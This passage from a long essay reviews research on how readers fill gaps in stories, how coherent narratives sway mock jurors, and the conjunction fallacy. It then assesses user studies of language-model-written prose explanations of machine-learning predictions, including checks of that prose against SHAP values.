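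Participants also had to judge whether particular actions had appeared in the stories. They were more likely to accept an unstated action if it belonged to the script than if it didn't. Reading several stories about similar activities made these errors more common, since participants could easily misremember an action from one story as part of another.

Long, Johns and Jonathan (2011) note in *A memory-retrieval view of discourse representation* that knowing more about a subject can make readers' recognition less accurate when the false options are inferences a knowledgeable reader would probably make. A plumber who reads about Dana's cistern may remember a worn washer that the text never mentioned, which a beginner is unlikely to do.

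In an experiment by Long and colleagues, people read that a woman either threw a bucket of water on a fire or placed it beside the fire, and then that the fire went out. They recognised the second sentence well in both cases, but they were more likely to recollect reading it, rather than merely find it familiar, when the two events were causally connected. The experiment tested memory for sentences that people had read, so it doesn't show that they would remember a step they had supplied themselves as vividly.

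The same kind of error occurs when people watch an event instead of reading about it. In *Event completion*, Strickland and Keil (2011) showed adults videos of someone launching an object, such as by kicking a ball, with the moment of contact cut out. If the next shot showed the ball in flight, people often reported that they had seen the contact. They did so less often if the next shot was irrelevant or the parts were out of order. The false memory arose within seconds, and seeing the ball in flight did not make people more likely to report other moments they hadn't seen.

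Papenmeier, Brockhoff and Huff (2019) replicated the effect with football clips in *Filling the gap despite full attention*. They told participants in advance that half the clips lacked the moment of contact, and asked them to watch for it. Participants still reported unseen contacts more often when fitting footage followed, even if they answered during the clip. A blank screen or irrelevant footage did not have this effect, so people seem to have inferred the contact from its result instead of predicting it.

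### When the author doesn't know the step either

Each revised text had an author who knew what was missing. Britton and Gülgöz could repair a gap because somebody knew why one event in the air war led to another, and McNamara and colleagues could mark an inference about heart disease as right or wrong. An explanation of something that nobody fully understands has some gaps that nobody yet knows how to fill.

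In a story, Dana taps the inlet valve with a spanner and the water stops. Neither Dana nor the writer knows why. A reader who knows about plumbing will probably infer that the tapping dislodged some grit, and may later remember reading about the grit. A reader who knows nothing about valves may accept that tapping them works. The grit is a good guess, but the text contains no evidence for it. The valve may have been about to close anyway, in which case the tapping fails the counterfactual test for causing the water to stop.

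Research on recall shows that an account with a moderate gap can be easier to remember than one that states every step, because the reader has to infer what is missing. Remembering an explanation well and retelling it fluently therefore doesn't show that the explanation was complete, since people may be including steps they inferred themselves.

An author who can't supply a missing step should at least avoid joining the events with "so" or "because", since readers may accept the connection without checking it. It would be better to write that the water stopped after Dana tapped the valve and that nobody has found out why. The football clips suggest that a general warning at the start would not be enough, since people filled in the missing kick even when they knew that some kicks were missing. A note where the step is missing might work better, but none of these experiments tested one.

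Researchers who explain a language model can be in the same position as Dana, with evidence for two features but none for how one leads to the other. A reader can supply a sensible intermediate step, but only an intervention experiment or other evidence from the model can show whether the model computes it.

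## When a coherent story is taken for strong evidence

Although readers can fully understand an explanation and still doubt it, people often believe an account partly because it is coherent. Psychologists have studied this most closely in jurors, who hear evidence out of order and with gaps, and must decide what happened.

According to the "story model" of psychologists Nancy Pennington and Reid Hastie, jurors construct a story that explains the evidence, learn the possible verdicts from the judge, and choose the verdict that best fits their story. Hastie and Pennington (1996) write in *The O.J. Simpson Stories* that for a juror to accept a story, it has to account for most of the evidence, which they call coverage, and be coherent, meaning that it contains no contradictions, fits what the juror knows about the world, and has no important parts missing. Jurors are more confident in a story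 if they can't think of another coherent one.

Only some of these criteria compare the story with the evidence. Plausibility depends on what a juror already believes. Hastie and Pennington suggest, for example, that African-American jurors in the Simpson murder trial found it easier to believe that a racist detective had planted evidence, because they knew of more cases of police misconduct. The missing parts of a story are often motives, which jurors readily infer.

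In an early experiment, people read 119 statements from the trial of a man named Johnson, who had killed Caldwell after a quarrel outside a bar. They gave a verdict and then took an unexpected memory test. According to the summary in OnFiction's *juries and stories* (2011), people who chose "guilty" remembered more of the statements that belonged to the prosecution's story. They also claimed to remember statements that followed from that story but that they had never read, much as readers of a story about a doctor's visit remember a wait it didn't mention. People who chose "not guilty" did the same with the defence's story.

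This doesn't prove that the story led to the verdict. Pennington and Hastie (1993), in *A Theory of Explanation-Based Decision Making*, point out that people might choose a verdict first and then construct a story to justify it. To test whether the story affected the verdict, they varied how easy each side's story was to construct.

### The same evidence in a different order

Mock jurors listened to 50 prosecution statements and then 50 defence statements, and chose between murder and not guilty. Each side's statements came either in story order, which followed the events as they had happened, or in witness order, which followed the testimony at the original trial. The share who chose "guilty" varied widely:

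| | Defence in story order | Defence in witness order |
|---|---|---|
| Prosecution in story order | 59% | 78% |
| Prosecution in witness order | 31% | 63% |

On average, story order raised the conviction rate by about 22 percentage points when the prosecution used it and lowered it by about 26 when the defence did. When both sides used the same order, the conviction rate was about 60%, whichever order it was, so the advantage came from having a story that was easier to construct than the other side's.

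According to OnFiction, people were most confident in their verdicts when they heard the evidence in story order. Pennington and Hastie also found that how strong one side's case seemed depended partly on the order of the other side's evidence. This supports their claim that jurors are more confident in a story when there is no good alternative story.

Story order may have helped some jurors notice real connections in the evidence, but conviction rates of 78% and 31% can't both be the right response to the same 100 statements. Better memory doesn't seem to explain the difference. In Pennington and Hastie's 1992 follow-up, story order again affected verdicts, although people remembered the evidence equally well in every condition.

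Simply letting one side go first has less effect. In *Speak Last and Step-by-Step* (2025), Qiao and Lagnado gave 159 people four pieces of prosecution evidence and four of defence evidence, and varied which side came first. The order made no detectable difference when people judged only after each side's full case. When they judged after every piece of evidence, the side that came last had an advantage. The average estimate of the probability of guilt was 67% if the prosecution came last and 48% if the defence did.

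Qiao and Lagnado also calculated the probability of guilt implied by each person's own estimates of how strong the evidence was. People who judged the evidence piece by piece came close to this figure. Those who judged whole cases, with the prosecution first, answered 50% on average when their estimates implied 63%. Judging evidence in small pieces therefore seems to make people's conclusions more consistent with their own assessments of it, but it gives too much influence to whoever speaks last.

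### Causes, motives and sources

People who think in stories can still reason sensibly about causes. For *What's the story?* (2008), Hastie had 20 students think aloud as they decided whether a company was liable for punitive damages. In one case, an employee had been abducted at a poorly guarded shopping mall. Fifteen students relied mainly on a chronological narrative. Twelve considered whether the company's actions had caused the harm, and seven of those used the counterfactual test without being told about it. They asked, for instance, whether the assault would still have happened if the mall had hired more guards.

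The students also added motives, most often corporate greed. A motive helps connect the events of a story, but a juror who infers greed from the company's conduct can't then use that greed as further evidence about the conduct.

In *Implications of the Story Model for the Trial Judge's Behavior*, Hastie and Pennington conclude that jurors give too little weight to the credibility of sources and the strength of each inference. They advise judges to give jurors explicit guidance on both. They had not tested their model on extremely violent or racially charged cases, though, and a few of their mock jurors appeared to skip some of the steps it describes.

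Knowing the story in advance can also affect the verdict. *The Role of "Stories" in Civil Jury Judgments* (Hastie, 1999) mentions an unpublished experiment in which 75% of mock jurors convicted when the opening statement had prepared them for the prosecution's story, compared with 40% when it had prepared them for the defence's.

### Details that make a story more convincing

Adding a cause or a motive to a story can make it more convincing, but it can't make it more probable. By the conjunction rule, two things can't be more likely to be true together than either of them is alone:

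P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B given A) ≤ P(A)

Suppose that the cisterns in 1,000 houses run all night. In 600 of them the inlet valve has failed to close, in 180 of those 600 a piece of grit is holding it open, and in 45 of those 180 the grit came from recent work on the pipes. Someone who knows only that a cistern is running should then judge the possible explanations like this:

| Explanation | Houses | Probability |
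|---|---|---|
| The valve failed to close. | 600 | 60% |
| The valve failed to close because of grit. | 180 | 18% |
| The valve failed to close because of grit from recent pipe work. | 45 | 4.5% |

The longest explanation can't be more likely than the two shorter ones, because in every house where it is true, they are true too. It sounds the best because it leaves the fewest questions open. If Dana learns that a plumber worked on the pipes last week, the longest explanation becomes much more likely, but still no more likely than the others. Until she learns that, the plumber's visit is only a guess, and including it adds one more thing that could be wrong.

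Tversky and Kahneman (1983), in *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning*, called violations of this rule the conjunction fallacy. Their best-known example is Linda, who is bright and outspoken and was concerned about discrimination as a student. Asked whether Linda was more likely to be a bank teller or a bank teller active in the feminist movement, 85% of their participants chose the second (reported in Charness, Karni and Levin, 2010).

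In another of Tversky and Kahneman's examples, adding a cause made an event seem more likely. They asked one group how likely it was that a flood somewhere in North America would drown more than 1,000 people in the following year, and another group how likely it was that an earthquake in California would cause such a flood. The average estimates were 2.2% for the flood and 3.1% for the earthquake and flood, although any flood caused by the earthquake would also count as a flood in North America. The earthquake helped people imagine how so many could drown.

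Critics argue that the Linda example exaggerates the problem. Some people may take "bank teller" to mean a bank teller who isn't a feminist, or "probable" to mean something like "plausible". People make the mistake much less often if the question asks how many out of 100 people like Linda fit each description. Charness and colleagues found that people also made it less often when they were offered a little money for a correct answer, and less often still when they could consult others. The objection about what "bank teller" means doesn't apply to the flood example, because each person saw only one description and couldn't contrast it with the other.

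The same arithmetic applies to any explanation with several steps. If each of six steps has a 90% chance of being right, given that the steps before it are right, the chance that the whole explanation is right is 0.9^6, or about 53%. A reader who finds every step convincing could easily be much more confident than that. But a shorter explanation isn't always more useful. "The valve failed to close" is the most likely of the three explanations in the table to be right, but Dana can't work out from it what to clean.

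### Half of the evidence

A coherent story is easier to construct from half of the evidence than from all of it, because fewer facts can contradict it. In *On the Evaluation of One-sided Evidence*, Brenner, Koehler and Tversky (1996) showed some people the arguments for one side of a legal dispute and others the arguments for both. They then asked both groups to predict how many jurors who had seen both sides would favour the plaintiff.

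People who had seen one side predicted too many votes for it. They were also more confident than people who had seen both sides, but generally less accurate. They knew they had seen only one side but didn't allow for it enough. Asking them to assess the other side's strength as well reduced the bias. "Accurate" here means close to the jurors' actual votes, so the experiment doesn't show which side deserved to win.

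People often don't realize that they are missing information. For *The illusion of information adequacy* (2024), Gehlbach, Robinson and Fletcher asked 1,261 Americans whether a school that was running out of water should merge with another school. Some read arguments for both options, while others read only the arguments for merging or only those for staying separate. What they read strongly influenced their recommendation. People who read only one side felt about as well informed as people who read both, felt just as competent to decide, and expected most others to agree with them.

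*How Well Do Jurors Reason?* describes a range among mock jurors, from those who select evidence to construct a single story and ignore whatever doesn't fit, to those who construct several stories and compare each with the evidence. Jurors who stick to one story tend to choose more extreme verdicts and to be very certain of them. This is a correlation between people, so it doesn't show that making someone consider a second story would lower their certainty.

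Offering a second story may backfire if that story is weak. Hastie writes that a weak defence story is worse than none, citing a 2002 study by McKenzie, Lee and Chen. In Hastie's earlier data, 48% to 54% of mock jurors convicted after a weak defence story and 42% to 45% after no defence story, a difference that was not statistically significant. If the effect is real, people can't be ignoring missing evidence completely, because if they were, even a weak defence would help a little. They may assume that some reasonable defence exists and become more suspicious when they hear a bad one.

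### Stories and statistics a day later

A story can also influence belief for longer than better evidence does. In *Stories, Statistics, and Memory* (Graeber, Roth and Zimmermann, 2024), people judged products from either a statistic that summarised many reviews or one reviewer's story. After a day, the average effect on beliefs had faded by 73% for a statistic but only 32% for a story.

A story that initially affects someone's estimate less than a statistic can therefore have the larger effect a day later. If the statistic changes the estimate by 20 percentage points and the story changes it by 12, about 5 points of the statistic's effect and 8 of the story's will remain the next day. At these rates, the story's effect will be larger after a day if it starts at more than about 40% of the statistic's.

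Graeber and colleagues attribute the difference to memory. People recalled a story more easily when its content resembled the question that prompted them, and similar but irrelevant information made recall harder. A story has more content that can match a question than a percentage does, and people easily confuse one percentage with another.

In this experiment, coherence may matter less than having something distinctive to remember. But the result still suggests caution when presenting a single example next to a success rate. Someone who reads that tapping the valve worked for Dana but fails in nine houses out of ten may remember only Dana's success the next day.

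### Mechanisms

Almost all of this research is about human affairs. The jurors judged crimes and negligence, the Americans judged a school merger, and the descriptions of Linda and the product reviews were about people and their opinions. In the earthquake and flood example, people judged a physical event but didn't have to understand how it would work.

People have a lifetime of experience with stories about other people, so they can notice when a motive makes no sense. They know much less about valves, which could make them easier to mislead about a mechanism because they can't tell when a step is wrong. But under the story model they might also be harder to convince, because motives hold a juror's story together and a valve has no motives. Pennington and Hastie expected engineers and doctors to base decisions on causal models of circuits and patients, much as jurors base theirs on stories,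 but when they proposed this they had done experiments only on legal decisions.

Rozenblit and Keil studied the illusion of explanatory depth in people's understanding of mechanisms and found it among students at different universities. People overrated their understanding most for devices with a high ratio of visible to hidden parts. Someone who can see how the parts move while using a device may mistake this for being able to explain it from memory. If so, a diagram of a mechanism could have a similar effect, since a reader can follow it easily while looking at it.

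Another likely cause is that people can explain a device at more than one level. Someone who knows that the float controls the valve has a correct explanation, and may stop there without noticing that they don't know how the lever arm turns the float's movement into pressure on the valve. People also rarely have to explain mechanisms, so they seldom find out what they don't know.

Fernbach and colleagues (2013) found the illusion of understanding for political policies, such as a cap-and-trade system for carbon emissions. After trying to explain step by step how a policy would work, people rated their understanding of it lower, and their views on it became more moderate. In three replications, Crawford and Ruscio (2021) also found that people's ratings of their understanding fell, but their views did not become more moderate.

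These experiments all measure how well people think they understand something. None tests whether people are more likely to believe a false account of a mechanism when it is told as a story rather than as exposition. The closest evidence comes from the juror experiments, which held the facts constant but concerned a killing rather than a mechanism, and from research on the illusion of explanatory depth, which concerns mechanisms but doesn't compare stories with exposition. Studies of AI systems come closer in one respect, because they can measure whether an explanation leads people to rely on a wrong prediction.

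### Is coherence evidence?

Philosophers disagree about how much making sense should count in an explanation's favor. Trout (2002) argues in *Scientific Explanation and the Sense of Understanding* that a sense of understanding is neither necessary nor sufficient for a good explanation, even though scientists and laypeople both use it to judge explanations. Trout attributes the feeling partly to overconfidence and partly to hindsight bias, the tendency to see an outcome as more predictable once we know it. Many scientific theories gave people this feeling but turned out to be false.

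Hindsight makes it easy to find events that seem to lead to a known outcome. If the water had kept running instead of stopping, a different selection of events would have seemed just as natural. Hastie and Pennington's own explanation of the Simpson verdict has this weakness. They believe their model would have predicted the acquittal if they had known enough about the jurors, but they acknowledge that they could only interpret the verdict after the fact.

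In *Narrative Explanation*, Velleman (2003) raises a different objection, specific to stories. A story leads its audience through a familiar sequence of emotions to a resolution, and the audience can mistake this sense of resolution for knowing why the events happened. In an example he discusses from Aristotle, a statue of a murdered man named Mitys falls on the murderer and kills him. The murder didn't make the statue fall, but the two events together form a satisfying story.

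Velleman's objection applies to Dana's story, which ends with the problem solved and the prospect of sleep. It applies much less to the process account of the same cistern, which has no emotional resolution. Trout's objection applies to both, because either can make readers feel that they understand the valve.

In *The Illusion of Depth of Understanding*, Ylikoski (2009) argues that scientists probably overrate their understanding too, and treats understanding as an ability distinct from the feeling of understanding. Someone who understands a mechanism can correctly say what would happen if part of it were different, so other people can check whether they understand it.

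The philosopher Henk de Regt defends a larger role for understanding. He argues that scientists can't apply a theory unless they can see roughly what follows from it without doing an exact calculation. He also accuses Trout of dismissing understanding altogether, but in *Paying the Price for a Theory of Explanation* Trout rejects this as a misreading. The two positions are easier to reconcile than this exchange suggests. Being able to see what follows from a theory is useful, but scientists can do this just as clearly when the theory is false.

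In *Scientific Understanding as Narrative Intelligibility*, Siegel connects understanding with narrative but distinguishes understanding from explanation. On a widely held view, X explains Y if changing X would change Y in a predictable way. Siegel accepts that a model showing such a relationship can explain something, but denies that providing the model is enough to understand it. This is a good reason to tell the story of a mechanism, but it doesn't justify treating the story as proof that the mechanism is real.

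The strongest case for coherence comes from ordinary scientific and detective work. In an inference to the best explanation, a person considers the available explanations and accepts the one that would, if true, best account for the evidence. The textbook *Inferring and Explaining* assesses stories by whether they explain the evidence as a scientist's or detective's theory would. People can't do without such inferences. Dana, for example, can't see inside the valve and has to judge from the noise and the water level what is probably wrong.

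Paul Thagard proposed a theory of explanatory coherence in 1989 and tested it with a computer model on scientific disputes and murder trials. In this theory, a hypothesis gains support by explaining more of the evidence and loses support if it contradicts other accepted claims or competes with a better explanation. Observations have some credibility of their own, so a story isn't accepted just because its parts fit together. A hypothesis also loses support if it needs many extra assumptions, which helps guard against the conjunction fallacy.

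Coherence is good evidence when the parts of an account come from independent sources and could have failed to fit. Suppose that grit causes half of all faults like Dana's, and that two plumbers each diagnose such faults correctly 70% of the time. If both examine the valve independently and blame grit, the probability that they are right is:

(0.7 × 0.7) / (0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3) = 0.84

If the second plumber merely repeats what the first said, the probability stays at 0.7, even though the two reports agree just as well. Similarly, when a writer adds steps to a story to make it coherent, the steps fit because the writer chose them to fit, so their coherence adds no evidence.

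The best available explanation can also be wrong because nobody has thought of the right one. If a juror has constructed only one story, it has no rivals because the juror has hardly looked for any. Thagard later argued that coherence is a reason to believe a theory if the theory goes on to explain new kinds of evidence and scientists find out why its mechanism works. Chemists once thought that burning things released a substance called phlogiston. This theory gave a coherent account of fire but failed as evidence accumulated about the weights of the materials involved.

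Dana can apply the same standard to the cistern. If grit is holding the valve open, lifting the float by hand shouldn't stop the water, but flushing out the valve should. If the arm has snagged, lifting the float should be enough. Both explanations fit the running water equally well, but lifting the float should distinguish them in a few seconds.

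## User studies of narrative explanations of model predictions

Most user studies of written AI explanations use models that predict one outcome, such as whether a loan applicant will repay, from a table of facts. A method such as SHAP estimates how much each fact contributed to the prediction, and a language model turns these estimates into prose. Researchers can then separate understanding from persuasion, because they can compare the prose with the estimates and the prediction with the true outcome.

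### From SHAP values to prose

Suppose a water company's model predicts whether a cistern will fail within a year from its age and the hardness of the water. The average prediction is 10%. Dana's cistern is 15 years old and has hard water, and its prediction is 30%. SHAP divides the difference of 20 percentage points between the two facts by adding them to the average one at a time. The size of each step depends on the order, so SHAP takes the average over all orders:

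| Order | Change due to age | Change due to hard water |
|---|---|---|
| Age first | 10% to 20%: +10 | 20% to 30%: +10 |
| Hard water first | 14% to 30%: +16 | 10% to 14%: +4 |
| Average (the SHAP value) | +13 | +7 |

The SHAP values and the average prediction always add up to the prediction for the case, here 10 + 13 + 7 = 30. Ten facts have more than 3.6 million possible orders, but some kinds of model allow shortcuts that still give exact SHAP values.

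A language model might turn the two values into this:

> The model predicts a 30% chance that this cistern will fail within a year, three times the average. The main reason is its age. After 15 years, the rubber seal in the valve has often worn thin. The hard water adds to the risk, because limescale can keep the valve from closing.

The seal and the limescale are not in the table. The prediction model had only an age and a hardness, and the language model added the rest from general knowledge.

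Researchers usually call a written explanation of a model's prediction a narrative, although it has no characters or plot. *Explingo* (Zytek, Pido and colleagues, 2024) uses the word for any explanation in natural language. In *On the Importance and Evaluation of Narrativity in Natural Language AI Explanations*, Cedro and Martens (2026) object that much of this prose merely lists facts by importance. They want explanations to have a beginning, middle and end and to show causes and effects. In their example, about a 22-year-old who wants to borrow 3,632 euros, the model "starts by looking at" the amount, and then the applicant's age pulls the assessment back.

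This version is easier to read than a list, but the language model invented its sequence. SHAP averages over every order in which the facts could be added, so its values contain no information about which fact the prediction model used first. The language model has turned simultaneous contributions into something like an account of a process, with the prediction model as the main character.

### Convincing readers

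*Tell Me a Story! Narrative-Driven XAI with Large Language Models* (Martens, Hinns and colleagues, 2023) introduced XAIstories, which had GPT-4 write a plausible, fluent story from a table of SHAP values. The researchers showed some of these stories to 66 members of the public and 36 data scientists. The public found the story a convincing interpretation of the prediction in 93.2% of cases, and the data scientists in 77.8%.

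The public saw descriptions of the facts and the finished text, but not the SHAP values, so they had little to check the text against. The data scientists saw the values, and five objected that the texts made assumptions that might be wrong. Of the data scientists, 38.9% said the texts made them more confident in their understanding, but 91.7% expected the texts to do this for a general audience.

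A reader without the table could miss problems in one of the paper's sample texts. The text describes an unemployed loan applicant as living in "their own house", while the table lists the applicant as renting. It also calls savings of less than 100 German marks "significant".

In another of the team's surveys, 82 people saw photographs that an image classifier had mislabelled, such as a lighthouse labelled a missile. They wrote their own explanation of each mistake and compared it with one by GPT-4. For some explanations, GPT-4 had information about which part of the picture had affected the label. Blurring the cloud behind the lighthouse, for instance, changed the label, and GPT-4 suggested that the cloud looked like a missile's trail. People found these explanations at least as convincing as their own 75.4% of the time. For the control explanations, which GPT-4 wrote without this information,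 the figure was 66.8%. Evidence about the classifier therefore made the explanations only slightly more convincing.

In an early pilot study reported in *LLMs for XAI*, Zytek, Pidò and Veeramachaneni (2024) showed 20 people explanations of house-price and school-grade predictions as both prose and bar charts. Twelve preferred the prose, four preferred the charts and the rest had no preference. The comparison favoured prose because the researchers used only the prose versions they had rated best out of a larger set.

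*Can AI Help Explain AI?* (Truss, Schmitt and Feuerriegel, 2026) found the same kind of effect with a newer language model, GPT-5.6 Sol. In the study, 128 people saw seven charts explaining predictions, with and without text written by GPT-5.6 Sol. On five-point scales, the text raised agreement with "I understand how the model works" from 3.61 to 3.96 and trust in the prediction from 3.76 to 4.01.

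Truss and colleagues estimate that nearly all of the increase in trust came through the increase in perceived understanding. But people rated both after reading the same text, which may have just improved their general impression. Some of the text also gave them other reasons for trust. For example, the explanation for a model that inspects circuit boards mentioned that similar charts had raised human inspectors' accuracy from 88.6% to 96.3%. The study didn't test whether people understood the models better, or whether the predictions they trusted more were correct.

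### Testing readers

Martens and colleagues did test understanding, in a separate survey of 68 people. Each person took the role of a bank employee and answered four kinds of question about a credit model, once with a story and once with a SHAP plot:

| Question | Correct with story | Correct with plot |
|---|---|---|
| Which sentence best summarises the reason for the assessment? | 83.8% | 33.8% |
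| How would changing two of the facts probably affect the decision? | 64.7% | 48.5% |
| Which statement matches the explanation? | 67.6% | 61.7% |
| Would you grant the loan? (share agreeing with the model) | 44.1% | 44.1% |

The first difference is enormous, but the question favored readers of the story. The instructions required GPT-4 to end the story with a summary, so its readers could look for the option that matched the last lines, while readers of the plot had to compose a summary themselves. Readers of the story needed only a good textbase to answer the question, in the sense used for texts about the heart or the cistern.

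The second question comes closer to testing a situation model, and the advantage on that question is 16 percentage points. The reported p-value of 0.029 is for a one-sided test. The more usual two-sided test would give about 0.06. The story and the plot also concerned different applicants, so one case may have been easier than the other.

The results still suggest that untrained readers get more from prose than from a SHAP plot. They don't show that the story form was responsible, because the comparison didn't include a plain list of the same facts in words. A reader who can't interpret the plot's bars and colours might do as well with a list item such as "Account overdrawn: counts strongly against the applicant" as with a story.

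People's impressions of their speed also did not match their measured times. In this survey, 72.1% favoured the stories for speed, but participants took 10.6% longer on average to answer with a story than with a plot. This difference was not significant.

Two studies of ordinary data charts fit this pattern of prose being slower but not worse. *Lost in Translation* (2025) compared charts with different amounts of text, and people who had a full paragraph chose the correct conclusion most often. In *Accessible Text Descriptions for UpSet Plots* (2025), a study of charts that show overlapping groups, people took an average of 2 minutes 45 seconds with text and 2 minutes 3 seconds with the chart, and gained roughly the same types of insight from each. These charts showed data rather than how a model works, so there was less to explain.

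### Making decisions

An explanation may also help people decide when to follow a prediction. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues (2026) tested this with 320 people. Half judged whether students would pass a class, and half judged whether people's incomes were above a threshold. After some practice, each participant made 20 judgments. Each time, they saw a table of facts and a prediction by GPT-4o, made a choice, rated their confidence and then learned the right answer.

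For each task, one group saw only the prediction, and the others also saw an explanation that was neutral, persuasive or extremely persuasive. For the extremely persuasive explanations, the researchers asked GPT-4o to write in a style of propaganda and logical fallacies. GPT-4o made both the predictions and the explanations, and the researchers did not use SHAP or any other method to measure which facts had mattered. The explanations were therefore arguments for a prediction that could not be checked against measured contributions.

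The explanations did not detectably change the accuracy of people's decisions (p = 0.44) or how well their confidence matched it. But people followed the prediction significantly more often when it came with a neutral explanation than when it came alone (p = 0.03), and marginally more often when it came with a persuasive one. Reliance seemed to drop back with extremely persuasive explanations.

Marusich and colleagues found that people followed right predictions more often than wrong ones, especially when there was no explanation. With explanations, reliance on wrong predictions rose at least as much as reliance on right ones. They had not planned this analysis in advance, so it needs replication.

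Some arithmetic shows how people could rely on the model more without becoming more accurate. There were only two possible answers, so following a right prediction gave a right answer and following a wrong one gave a wrong answer. GPT-4o was right about 70% of the time, which means that:

change in accuracy = 0.7 × (rise in reliance on right predictions) − 0.3 × (rise in reliance on wrong predictions)

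If reliance rises by 3 percentage points on right predictions and 7 on wrong ones, accuracy stays the same. If it rises by 5 points on both, accuracy goes up by 2 points, even though the explanation hasn't helped anyone tell right predictions from wrong ones. An experiment of this size could easily miss a gain this small. The results are therefore poor evidence that the explanations harmed decisions on average, but they also provide no evidence that the explanations helped people spot mistakes.

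The experiment also provides little evidence about stories, despite the paper's title. The sample neutral explanation for the income task is a numbered list of factors. The extremely persuasive one is closer to a story, with a heroine who wields her degree "like a sword of triumph" and breaks barriers. People relied less on extremely persuasive explanations than on neutral ones, but the propaganda may have put them off more than any storytelling did.

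People also took much longer to decide after reading the extremely persuasive texts, even though the timer started only once the whole text had appeared. The share of people who did better than the AI was 30% when they saw only its prediction, 31% with neutral explanations, and 23% to 24% with the two persuasive kinds. This difference could be due to chance.

### Language models as test readers

In *Quality Without Usefulness*, Lukassen, Herrmann and colleagues (2026) tried more tasks, but used two language models, GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1, in place of human readers. The same two models wrote the explanations, which concerned a household's weekly electricity consumption. The models acting as readers always received the prediction and the facts behind it, and usually the SHAP values. The main comparisons tested whether adding prose to this information helped.

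The prose explanation made no detectable difference when readers estimated how large the prediction's error was. In one version of this task, the researchers sometimes replaced the explanation with one for a different week. Readers' average confidence on a five-point scale was 3.81 without prose, 3.95 with the right explanation and 3.90 with the wrong one. The difference between the two explanations was not significant, so confidence may have depended more on having a text than on its content. The effect is small, though, and in another version of the task the prose didn't raise confidence significantly.

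In the last task, the test readers had to recognise unreliable predictions. In half of the cases, Lukassen and colleagues had corrupted the consumption figures, making them too low for cold weeks and too high for warm weeks. The explanations of these cases accurately described the SHAP values, which were based on false data.

| Share of predictions called unreliable | Without prose | With prose |
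|---|---|---|
| Normal data | 5% | 2% |
| Corrupted data | 30% | 15% |

Lukassen and colleagues conclude that the prose gave false reassurance. The table supports this, but it also shows that the prose made the test readers less suspicious of good data. D-prime, a standard measure of how well someone tells two kinds of case apart, is about 1.1 with or without the prose. The prose therefore seems to have made the test readers more willing to call any prediction reliable, without making them much worse at telling the two kinds apart. This can still be harmful in practice, since failing to raise a warning may matter more than raising a false alarm.

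Results from language models may not hold for people, and Lukassen and colleagues call for a study with human readers. They suspect that fluent text would mislead people even more than it misleads the models, but this is a guess.

### Checking the prose against the table

If readers can't tell whether an explanation is accurate, a program might check it for them. Ichmoukhamedov and colleagues used a second language model to extract four things about each fact that a text mentions: how important the text makes it, whether it raises or lowers the prediction, its value, and any assumption about why it matters. From the paragraph about Dana's cistern, this model should extract that age ranks first in importance, raises the risk, and has a value of 15 years, along with the assumption that seals wear out. A program then compares the first three with the original table and scores each by the share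 of extracted items that match.

In a small test, the check rejected all 60 texts that the researchers had based on scrambled tables and only one of 53 correct texts by human writers.

With detailed instructions, the four language models tested gave the right direction for 96% to nearly 100% of facts and the right rank for 82% to 91%. Each text covered four facts. If 98% of directions are right and errors are independent, all four directions would be right in 0.98^4, or 92%, of texts, and about 8% of texts would give the wrong direction for at least one fact.

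The language models did much worse when the researchers reversed the direction of every contribution in the table, so that scoring goals, for example, lowered a football team's chance of an award. The prose restored the original direction for 15% to 31% of the facts, depending on the language model. This is a serious weakness, because a strange table may be the only sign that a prediction model has learned something wrong. If the water company's model had learned that old cisterns are safer, the language model might write that age raises the risk, and nobody would notice the fault.

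The program can't compare the assumptions with the table, because they aren't in it. Ichmoukhamedov and colleagues didn't count them, but scored each one by its perplexity, a measure of how unexpected a sentence is to a language model. If the model gives the successive words of a sentence the probabilities p₁ to pₙ, then:

perplexity = (p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ)^(−1/n)

The researchers rewrote 47 assumptions to make them unreasonable, and perplexity rose for all but five. It didn't consistently rise for texts based on reversed tables, probably because the language models generated plausible reasons for the false directions. Perplexity is at best a measure of plausibility, so "Limescale can keep the valve from closing" would probably score well even if it had nothing to do with the prediction.

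Explingo, a system by Zytek and colleagues, uses one language model to write the explanation and another to grade it. If the grade is too low, a program can show the reader a chart instead. On 50 test texts, the accuracy grades matched human grades 96% of the time. The grader did worse on some new material. It marked a correct explanation of a prediction about a poisonous mushroom as inaccurate, and it apparently rejected phrases such as "the larger file size" because it had no information about typical sizes.

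Giving Explingo sample texts to imitate made its prose more fluent and concise but lowered its accuracy grades. With no samples, it averaged 4.0 out of 4 for accuracy and 2.5 for fluency, compared with 3.1 and 3.6 with five handwritten samples. Some of the drop in accuracy may come from the grader's mistakes, but a style that readers like could also make errors more likely.

*An Agentic Approach to Generating XAI-Narratives* (2026) describes a system that builds on these checks by sending errors back to the language model for correction. *Fairness in Explainable AI Narratives* (2026) applies similar checks to explanations about people from different social groups. It also measures tone, because two equally accurate texts can differ in how encouraging they sound.

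Measures of how narrative a text is can't replace these checks. Cedro and Martens proposed seven such measures, one of which gives a better score to texts with phrases like "therefore" and "as a result". XAIstories did better on them than most of the other systems. But its sample text about the 22-year-old says the size of the loan may be a sign that the applicant can repay, when the SHAP values show that it counted against the applicant. Two versions of Explingo even gave the applicant's age opposite effects, yet a reader who saw only one of these texts would have no reason to doubt it.

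### What SHAP values leave out

Even prose that matches its table perfectly explains only which facts mattered and by how much. In the cistern example, age adds 10 points without the water hardness and 16 with it, so the two facts reinforce each other. A different model might always add 13 points for this age and 7 for hard water. Both models have the same SHAP values for Dana's cistern, so the same paragraph could describe either one. But if the company didn't know how hard the water was, the first model would predict 20% and the second 23%.

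Readers therefore can't always tell from SHAP values what would happen if a fact were different, however clear the prose. Lukassen and colleagues tested this by changing the three most influential facts in each case and running the prediction model again. Their test readers had to predict whether the output would rise, fall or stay about the same, and guessing would be right 33% of the time. They were right 53% of the time with SHAP values alone and 58% with prose as well, a difference that could be due to chance.

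This limit also affects the ratings of understanding. In the pilot by Zytek and colleagues, people rated the prose 4.44 out of 5 on average for helping them understand how the algorithm works, although each text covered only the three most important facts. None of the texts described any steps between those facts and the prediction, whereas published accounts of language-model circuits try to describe such steps.

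## Published accounts of language-model circuits

Researchers look for circuits in a language model to find the steps between a prompt and an answer. A circuit is a set of features that influence one another and together produce an output. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) describes the ideal explanation as a causal chain "without any unexplained gaps".

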